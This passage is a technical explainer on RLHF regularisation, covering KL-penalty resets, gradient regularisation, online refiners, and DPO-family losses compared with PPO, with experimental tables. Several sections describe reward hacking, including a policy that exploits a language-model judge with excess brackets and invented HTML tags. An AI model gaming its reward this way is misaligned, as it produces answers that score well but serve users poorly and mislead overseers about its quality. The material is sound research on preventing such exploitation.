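This is also the best policy for a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/k. In the earlier three-response example, four rounds at β = 1 raise the probability of response C from 0.1% to 1.7%, 20%, 74% and finally 96%. One run at β = 0.25 has the same optimum.

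In theory, then, lowering β can achieve the same result as resetting the reference policy. Ten rounds at β = 0.3, for example, have the same optimum as one run at β = 0.03. Resets also remove the limit on total drift, because each further round lowers the effective coefficient.

Liu and colleagues introduced resets for reasoning models in 2025, in their work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). They reset the reference policy when the reward stopped improving, reasoning that the KL penalty had grown large enough to overwhelm the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that if this were the only reason resets help, a lower β would work just as well.

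They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a gold reward model in place of people. They trained with Dr.GRPO, resetting the reference policy every 200 steps in some runs, and tuned β separately for runs with and without resets. The table shows how often the gold model rated the policy's summary above the dataset's.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
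| Before RL | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the models and nothing for the fourth. Lowering β was less effective than resetting the reference. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried fixed-reference runs with β from 0.03 to 0.08, and none reached the gold scores of the reset runs, which used β between 0.2 and 0.4. They also tried keeping the original reference and dividing β by the round number, which gives the same optimum as resets in every round. This beat a constant β but fell short of resets. In another comparison, a run with resets and a run with a lower β ended with similar scores from the training reward model, but the reset run had a clearly higher gold score.

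However, the equivalence is not exact for these experiments, because they used the TRL library's standard penalty, which puts k3 in the loss and so has the gradient of the swapped divergence. Under that penalty, two rounds at β = 1 would give response C a probability of 90%, and one run at β = 0.5 would give it 83%. This mismatch could explain part of the gap between resets and a lower β.

### Flat and sharp optima

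Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage of resets to the kind of optimum that training finds. An optimum is sharp if a small change to the model's weights causes a large drop in reward, and flat if the reward hardly changes. At a sharp optimum, similar responses can get very different scores. If similar responses have similar true quality, some of those scores must be wrong.

They turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's error. Suppose the true scores of two similar responses never differ by more than d, but the reward model's scores for some similar pairs differ by more than K, where K is larger than d. Each such pair adds at least

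2 · (σ(K) − σ(d))²

to the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss, compared with the loss of a perfect reward model. With d = 0.5 and K = 3, that is 0.22. If a tenth of the policy's pairs are like this, the average loss is at least 0.022 too high.

Ordinary gradient training tends to drift towards flatter regions, but mostly after the reward has levelled off, and resets give it time to do so. Within each round, the gradient first spikes and the reward rises quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, the optimum becomes flatter and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's own answers. The next round starts from a policy that the reward model can score accurately. Longer rounds gave better results, as this account predicts, but rounds of 400 steps took too much compute for the main experiments.

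Gradients shrink whenever a run settles down, so these measurements don't prove that flatness makes the reward model more accurate. Gradient regularisation is a more direct test. It drops the KL penalty and penalises large gradients instead, maximising

J − (γ/2) · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's gradient, the code computes the ordinary gradient, nudges the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two, divided by the size of the nudge, shows how quickly the gradient is changing. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one set of runs, which matters little when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds. It also requires no reference policy.

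Ackermann and colleagues compared the options on AlpacaFarm's general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the final answers.

| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
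| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every size, but the advantage of resets disappeared. The researchers repeated the full pipeline three times for the 1.5B model, and the average win rates were 30.4% with a fixed reference, 30.6% with resets and 32.6% with gradient regularisation. On both summaries and instructions, resets helped less as the starting model's win rate rose. This could be a coincidence, since there were only seven models across the two tasks, but developers also have the most reason to replace a reference when it is weak.

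The proofs also assume a policy that draws continuous actions from a normal distribution, but a language model chooses among discrete tokens. A reward model can still be wrong where its scores are flat. If it overrates all long answers by about the same amount, small changes to a long answer won't reveal the error.

### Using the reference as an editor

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, keep the reference model but give it a different job. After the policy writes a response, the reference model receives the prompt and the response, with instructions to copy the response if it is good and otherwise to make as few corrections as possible. If the corrected version y′ earns a higher reward than the original, the code adds a penalty of

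−η · log π(y′ | x),

which trains the policy to write the corrected version. Corrections that don't raise the reward are discarded. The pull on the policy therefore weakens as its answers improve, however far it has moved from the reference.

Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with PPO on chat prompts and programming problems. The reward levelled off early with an ordinary KL penalty, rose and then collapsed without any constraint, and kept rising with the refiner. But they had deliberately chosen conditions in which a fixed reference would hinder training, by raising the learning rate until the run with the KL penalty began to collapse and then adjusting β to steady it.

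The chat result is also hard to interpret because it is a rise in a reward model's score as the policy moves further from the reference, and overoptimisation would produce the same pattern. The refiner offers little protection against overoptimisation, since its corrections are selected using the same reward model.

The programming results are better evidence because tests check the answers. DAPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 25.2% to 29.3%, and adding the refiner raised it to 33.0%. Training with the refiner took 48% longer, and the comparison doesn't show what DAPO would have achieved with the extra time. The listed settings also include a KL coefficient of 0.01 for DAPO, which normally has no KL penalty, so the baseline may have been more constrained than standard DAPO.

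### A weaker penalty where the reference is unsure

The ordinary penalty has the same weight at every token. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, instead multiply each token's penalty by the reference's certainty at that point,

( (H_max − H) / H_max )^m,

where H is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, H_max is the highest entropy possible and m controls how sharply the penalty falls. Suppose the vocabulary has 16 characters and the reference is split evenly between two of them. H is then 0.69 and H_max is 2.77, so the certainty is 0.75. With m = 10, the penalty drops to 6% of its usual size. The same even split in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a certainty of 0.94 and leaves 52% of the penalty, so a value of m that works for a small vocabulary may do little for a large one.

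Vassoyan and colleagues taught a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out its working, then used reinforcement learning to train it on eight digits. Most of the working was familiar, but the model tended to fail at a few "critical tokens", where it had to process the extra digit and could treat the number as shorter. The reference was much less certain at these tokens than at others. Under the ordinary penalty, the policy often learned the right choice and then moved back towards the reference's probabilities. With the weighted penalty, it kept the right choice and became much more accurate.

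This result is limited because the model had only 85 million parameters, the task was narrow, and the training algorithm was A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. The method also can't correct the reference's confident mistakes, because it keeps the penalty at nearly full strength wherever the reference is confident. In RLHF, the reference is often unsure where an answer could continue in several ways. Loosening the penalty at those points would help the policy find better answers, but would also give it more freedom to exploit the reward model.

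### Training only a small adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which changes training can make to the weights. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B · A. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used LoRA and PPO to train LLaMA 7B with a reward model based on human preferences. They ran each version three times and had other language models compare the answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model.

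| Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary KL | 46.7% |
| KL with negative estimates set to zero | 47.5% |
| None | 48.2% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8% |

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the policy and the reference each lie from their average. A published model trained without LoRA scored 46.7%, and the starting model scored 37.0%.

The KL penalty was unnecessary here, but the table gives results after 100 steps, around when most runs stopped improving. LoRA alone did not keep the policy close to the reference. After 180 steps, the KL divergence was about six times as large without the penalty as with it. Across all versions, win rates were highest at divergences of roughly 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token and fell significantly beyond that. For a 200-token answer, this is 10 to 24 nats in total, not far below some of the peaks in the gold-model experiments. Stopping early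 enough probably prevented much of the divergence that a penalty would have prevented.

Removing the penalty also slightly lowered accuracy. In biographies written by the models, 39.4% of the stated facts were correct with the ordinary penalty and 38.4% without it. For the published model trained without LoRA, the figure was 34.5%. Sun and colleagues suspect that LoRA itself limits harmful changes, but they didn't have enough computing power to test this by training all the weights without a penalty.

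### Dropping the penalty for checkable answers

In reasoning runs, developers have removed the penalty altogether. *DAPO* (2025) argues that a KL restriction isn't necessary when training a model to write long chains of reasoning, because the policy can move far from its starting point. This explains why a penalty would hinder training, but not why removing it would be safe. The paper reports raising Qwen2.5-32B's AIME 2024 score from 30 to 50 with five other changes, but doesn't measure the effect of dropping the penalty separately. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long outputs, followed *DAPO* in dropping the penalty.

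In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that ordinary PPO can also run without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They used λ = 1 and no bonus for randomness. Training was stable at every size, and with a tenth as many training steps, the largest model outperformed DeepSeek's reasoning model built on the same base. The stability may have come from other choices, such as using batches of 8,192 responses and taking only one policy gradient step per batch.

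A program that compares final answers is as accurate on a strange response as on an ordinary one, so the reference policy isn't needed to keep responses similar to a reward model's training data. The penalty is also larger in these runs because the responses are long. In the earlier example, it subtracted 5 points from the score of a 10,000-token response, while a correct answer in Hu and colleagues' setup receives 1 point.

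Checkable rewards still need care. Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions and proofs because their program couldn't judge them reliably, and found that the policy could exploit more complicated reward functions. ProRL kept a KL penalty in its reasoning runs, and Ma and colleagues cite ProRL as evidence that the penalty can help a policy balance trying new approaches against repeating what already works.

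#### The same problems with a less reliable judge

Success on mathematics doesn't show that RLHF can do without the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on the same school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. In one version a program checked the answer, and in the other a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored it with access to the correct answer. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

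| | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy | Model as judge, 0.5B policy | Model as judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty for a smaller and a larger policy. When a program checked the answers, removing the penalty helped the smaller policy and made almost no difference to the larger one. When a language model judged them, the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty. The smaller policy learned to exploit the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The experiments used a single untuned β of 0.05, so a penalty with a better value might have hurt the smaller policy less.

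A reward model trained on human comparisons has a harder task than this judge, because most of its prompts have no correct answer to compare with. On AlpacaFarm, where the reward came from learned preferences, training without a penalty did worst of the four methods at every model size.

RLHF can drop the KL penalty if something else guards against errors in the reward. Wang and colleagues' regret method, whose gold score peaked above PPO's, has no KL penalty in its objective. Instead, it adds a bonus to the reward that discourages the policy from relying on a single high-scoring response. The bonus grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away. The method therefore still has to run the reference model to measure the divergence.

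### What developers do in 2026

Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the penalty is disappearing from recipes for training agents, which use tools over many steps. The developers of GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, removed it to speed up improvement. For TMax, a terminal agent that Lambert helped to develop, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

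Lambert writes that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy, but Ackermann and colleagues list K2 among the models that still use a penalty. One of them may mean the other kind of KL penalty, which is measured against the sampling policy. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as models trained without a KL penalty.

These developers still restrict the policy, but they now focus on the gap between the model being trained and the copy that generated the responses. In TMax, instability was absent when tasks took fewer than five turns and grew once they took more than ten. Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) estimates this gap for each token and leaves the token out of the update if the gap is too large. PPO's ratio triples when a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, but increases by only 20% when it rises from 0.5 to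 0.6. DPPO treats the second change as larger because it moves 10% of the total probability, compared with 0.2% for the first. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have similar rules.

Lambert also cites research by Shenfeld and colleagues suggesting that, even without a penalty, online reinforcement learning tends to find policies close to the original model among those that solve a new task. Models that stay closer forget less of what they could do before, so there is less reason to worry about forgetting. This doesn't protect against a faulty reward model, since the nearest policy with a high score may be one that exploits an error.

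### Choosing an option

No experiment has compared all these options across different rewards, starting models and run lengths, so the table below is partly based on judgement. A run counts as long if the reward has levelled off under the penalty and the developer wants to continue.

| Reward | Starting model | Run | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks answers | Weak at the task | Short or long | No KL penalty, large batches and few gradient steps per batch |
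| A program checks answers | Strong, with other skills to preserve | Short | No KL penalty, with regular tests of the other skills |
| A program checks answers | Strong, with other skills to preserve | Long | A small β, with a reset when the reward stalls |
| A language model judges answers | Weak or strong | Short or long | Gradient regularisation or a KL penalty, with some answers checked independently |
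| Reward model trained on comparisons | Weak | Short | A small fixed β, or gradient regularisation |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | Weak | Long | A higher β with resets, and an independent judge after every round |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | Strong | Short | A small fixed β, stopping when the independent judge's score peaks |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | Strong | Long | New comparisons and an updated reward model before any reset |

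## Training directly on comparisons instead of running PPO

RLHF with PPO involves training a reward model and keeping a reinforcement learning run stable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both by training the policy directly on the comparisons.

### From the best policy to a loss

The formula for the best policy, π* = π_ref · e^(r/β) / Z, starts from a reward and gives a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward instead:

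r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), but β · log Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt. It is therefore a prompt shift, and it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y_w preferred) = σ( β · log[ π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log[ π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] ).

DPO puts the policy being trained in place of π* and minimises −log P, averaged over the comparisons. For one pair, with β = 0.1, the calculation might look like this:

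| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference | −80 | −75 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −78 | −80 |
| Change | 2 | −5 |
| Implied score | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The scores differ by 0.7, so the loss is 0.40, as for a reward model with the same gap. The pair's weight in the gradient is also the same, 0.33, but DPO multiplies it by β and applies it to the two log-probabilities. Before training, both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69.

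DPO needs no reward model, no value model and no sampling during training. It keeps the reference policy because each score measures a change from it. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form for some policy after adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons leave that amount undetermined, but DPO's form fixes it, so DPO needs no baseline to remove it. The resulting level does not measure quality. With β = 0.1, a score of 0.2 means only that a response has become e², or about 7.4, times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

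### Where the probability goes

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the policy's log-probabilities were −83 and −85, the gap and the loss would be the same, even though both responses would be less likely than under the reference. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) notes that both probabilities usually fall during training. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may not be in the dataset.

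Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example. The reference policy generates responses A and B half the time each and never generates C, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which A beats B. A policy that generates A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss. The RLHF objective rules that policy out because its KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

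The example relies on people always preferring A. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that the divergence can be infinite even without this assumption, and even if DPO's scores are nearly correct for every response the reference writes. With a real reference, the divergence can be very large but not infinite. PPO measures the divergence on the policy's own responses, where such a drift would show up, while DPO uses the reference only on responses in the dataset.

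Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is computed on responses sampled from the policy, which need no labels. On summarisation, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and a lower KL divergence from the reference policy.

### Dropping the reference

The reward gap rule also applies to DPO. If the reference favours the rejected response by 20 nats and β = 0.1, the two responses become equally likely when the score gap reaches 2. By then, the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes such rankings as much harder to reverse.

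Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training, only about half of the training pairs had a higher average log-probability per token for the preferred response. Their method uses that average as the score and drops the reference:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ ).

Here |y| is a response's length in tokens, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the rejected one's. If the preferred response in the table has 60 tokens and the rejected one 50, their average log-probabilities per token are −1.3 and −1.6. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the loss is −log σ(0.6 − 0.5) = 0.64. This β only scales the scores, so its values can't be compared with DPO's.

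Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, go further and drop the separate supervised stage too. They had found that imitating only the preferred responses made the rejected ones likelier as well. ORPO therefore adds a small penalty to the imitation loss:

L = −log p(y_w) − λ · log σ( log[ odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ] ),

where p is e raised to the average log-probability and odds are p/(1 − p). For the same pair, the imitation term is 1.3 and the comparison term is 0.52. With λ = 0.1, the total is 1.35, so ORPO is mostly imitation with a slight push away from the rejected response.

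Meng and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers against its own. These are length-corrected win rates:

| | Supervised model | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 28.5% | 44.7% |

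SimPO depends heavily on the length correction. Without it, the win rate for the Mistral base model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Without the margin, the win rate was 16.8%.

SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues kept the KL divergence low with a small learning rate and varied data, but they warn that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also describes SimPO as potentially less stable than DPO under aggressive training.

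SimPO, which uses no reference model, had modest savings over a standard DPO run, taking about 20% less time and 10% less memory. The memory saving disappears if the developer computes the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset before DPO training and then unloads the model. This is possible because neither the reference model nor the data changes during training.

### Updating the reference

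Gorbatovski and colleagues keep the reference but update it toward the policy during training. Their method, TR-DPO, either copies the policy into the reference every few hundred steps or blends a fraction of the policy's weights into it at every step. As DPO moves the scores of the two responses in a pair apart, the pair's weight in the gradient shrinks. A full copy resets both scores to zero and the weight to 0.5, so training can separate the responses further. As with resets in online reinforcement learning, this removes the limit on how far the policy can drift in total.

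With Pythia 6.9B, TR-DPO improved the win rate on summaries by 8.4% over DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues also report better answers at equal KL divergence, though that comparison used GPT-4's ratings on only 150 prompts. TR-DPO updates the reference policy during training, so the reference's log-probabilities can't be computed in advance.

A developer can also start with a better reference. In a small test for *sDPO* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone DPO worked better as the reference than either the supervised model or a stronger 70-billion-parameter one. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with DPO or SimPO, makes it the reference, and then trains the original supervised model again on the same data. Pairs that the new reference ranks correctly start with more weight, and pairs it ranks wrongly start with less. This raised AlpacaEval 2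 scores by 2.5 points on average but required a second training run. The weighting may help by reducing the influence of mislabelled pairs, but it also reduces the influence of correctly labelled pairs that the first run failed to learn.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

DPO, SimPO and ORPO all use the difference between two responses' scores. Other methods learn from the same comparisons but give each response its own target, as in

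L = −log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l),

where s_w and s_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. For the scores of 0.2 and −0.5, this pointwise loss is 1.07. Lowering both scores by 1 raises it to 1.37, while DPO's loss stays at 0.40. A pointwise loss can therefore discourage the policy from making both responses less likely. But it also pushes every rejected response below zero, even if both responses were excellent and one was slightly better. Zero acts as a fixed baseline for every prompt, and unlike PPO's value model, it can't adjust to the prompt.

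Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this choice matters in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They gave every method the same supervised stage and a β to tune, then searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Pairwise losses did better than pointwise ones, mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Controlled experiments and real data both suggested that prompt-specific biases hurt pointwise losses. It made little difference whether a score measured a change from the reference or used ORPO's odds.

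After tuning, no method clearly beat DPO, so SimPO's lead in the earlier table may be partly due to the settings. ORPO improved with a separate supervised stage, but adding that stage removes its main practical advantage.

### PPO against DPO

The first results favoured DPO. When GPT-4 compared summaries with human-written ones, Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model won 61% of the time and their PPO model 57%. On a task of writing positive film reviews, DPO also earned more reward at equal KL divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that trained on the true reward, so PPO must have optimised its objective poorly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* attributes DPO's lead on this task to a weak reward model, but that can be at most part of the reason.

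Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more carefully in 2024 and got the opposite result. In their iterative DPO, the model generates new responses, a reward model or a program labels them, and the model is trained on the resulting pairs. Helpfulness is a reward model's score relative to a published model, and the coding rows give the share of problems solved.

| | Supervised | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
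| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness, Llama 2 7B | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Introductory coding problems, Code Llama 7B | 30.0% | | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| Introductory coding problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition coding problems, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO's lead depended on tuning. On the introductory problems, a basic version with batches of 64 solved only 18.0%, far below the supervised 34-billion-parameter model. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference policy raised it to 44.4%. A program determined the rewards in the coding experiments, so the results are limited evidence of how PPO performs with a learned reward model.

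Later work separated the benefit of new responses from that of PPO. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same human comparisons of summaries. They then sampled 25 new summaries per prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with the same DPO loss and settings. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries.

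| | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO won by 4.5 to 9.6 points, and it needed no new human labels, value model or PPO clipping. A second pass over the human comparisons raised the smaller DPO model to only 52.2%, so extra training explains little of the gain. Much of the benefit that developers credit to PPO may come from using a reward model to evaluate newly generated responses.

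### Why a reward model can help

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* works out when training a reward model should still help, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. This depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy network can represent the best policy.

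| | Policy network can represent the best policy | Policy network can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Same result | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better |
| Reward model can't | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better | Either can win |

When the reward model is capable but the policy is limited, RLHF finds the best policy that the limited model can represent. DPO finds the one that best fits the comparisons, which may earn less reward. If the reward model is limited and the policy is capable, RLHF optimises a distorted reward that DPO never uses. Small experiments with GPT-2 Large, in which the researchers froze parts of either the policy or the reward model, followed this pattern.

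The two methods can also differ when both networks are capable but data is limited. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose its first token according to how good the responses that follow tend to be, which is a more complicated function to learn. For an artificial two-token task where only k of d features affect the reward, the paper proves that with n comparisons the reward model's error is at most about √(k · log d / n), while DPO's is at least about d/n. With 5 relevant features out of 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons, these bounds are 0.02 and 0.1, ignoring constants. They cross at around two million comparisons, so the proof favours RLHF only when there are fewer comparisons than that.

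Swamy and colleagues argue more broadly that when checking an answer is easier than writing one, the data is enough to learn a simple reward model. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In their tests, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

They also tested two setups in which checking a summary is no easier than writing one. With two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human summary that the model can't see, online DPO scored 0.352 and ordinary DPO 0.354. Both results fit the argument, but the ROUGE-L result has a simpler explanation. A reward model can hardly learn to predict overlap with a text it can't see, and training on bad scores wouldn't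 help under any theory.

### Which method to use

DPO is the better starting point for a developer with a fixed set of comparisons and a modest budget, provided the responses resemble what the policy writes. If other models wrote them, it helps to train the policy to imitate good responses from the dataset first. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, this raised DPO's share of safe answers from 55.4% to 71.8%. SimPO is worth trying if the developer can tune it and monitor the KL divergence, and ORPO is worth trying if a single training run matters more than a slightly higher score. Updating the reference policy makes sense when DPO has stalled and an independent judge can confirm that further drift is improving the answers.

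If a good reward model is available, online DPO is the natural next step, since it adds sampling but no value model. PPO is easier to justify when rewards are accurate, tasks are long enough for token-level credit to matter, and the developer can pay for large batches and careful tuning. The case for PPO is weaker for ordinary chat. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better than iterative DPO's 36% of the time, worse 28% of the time, and tied the rest of the time.
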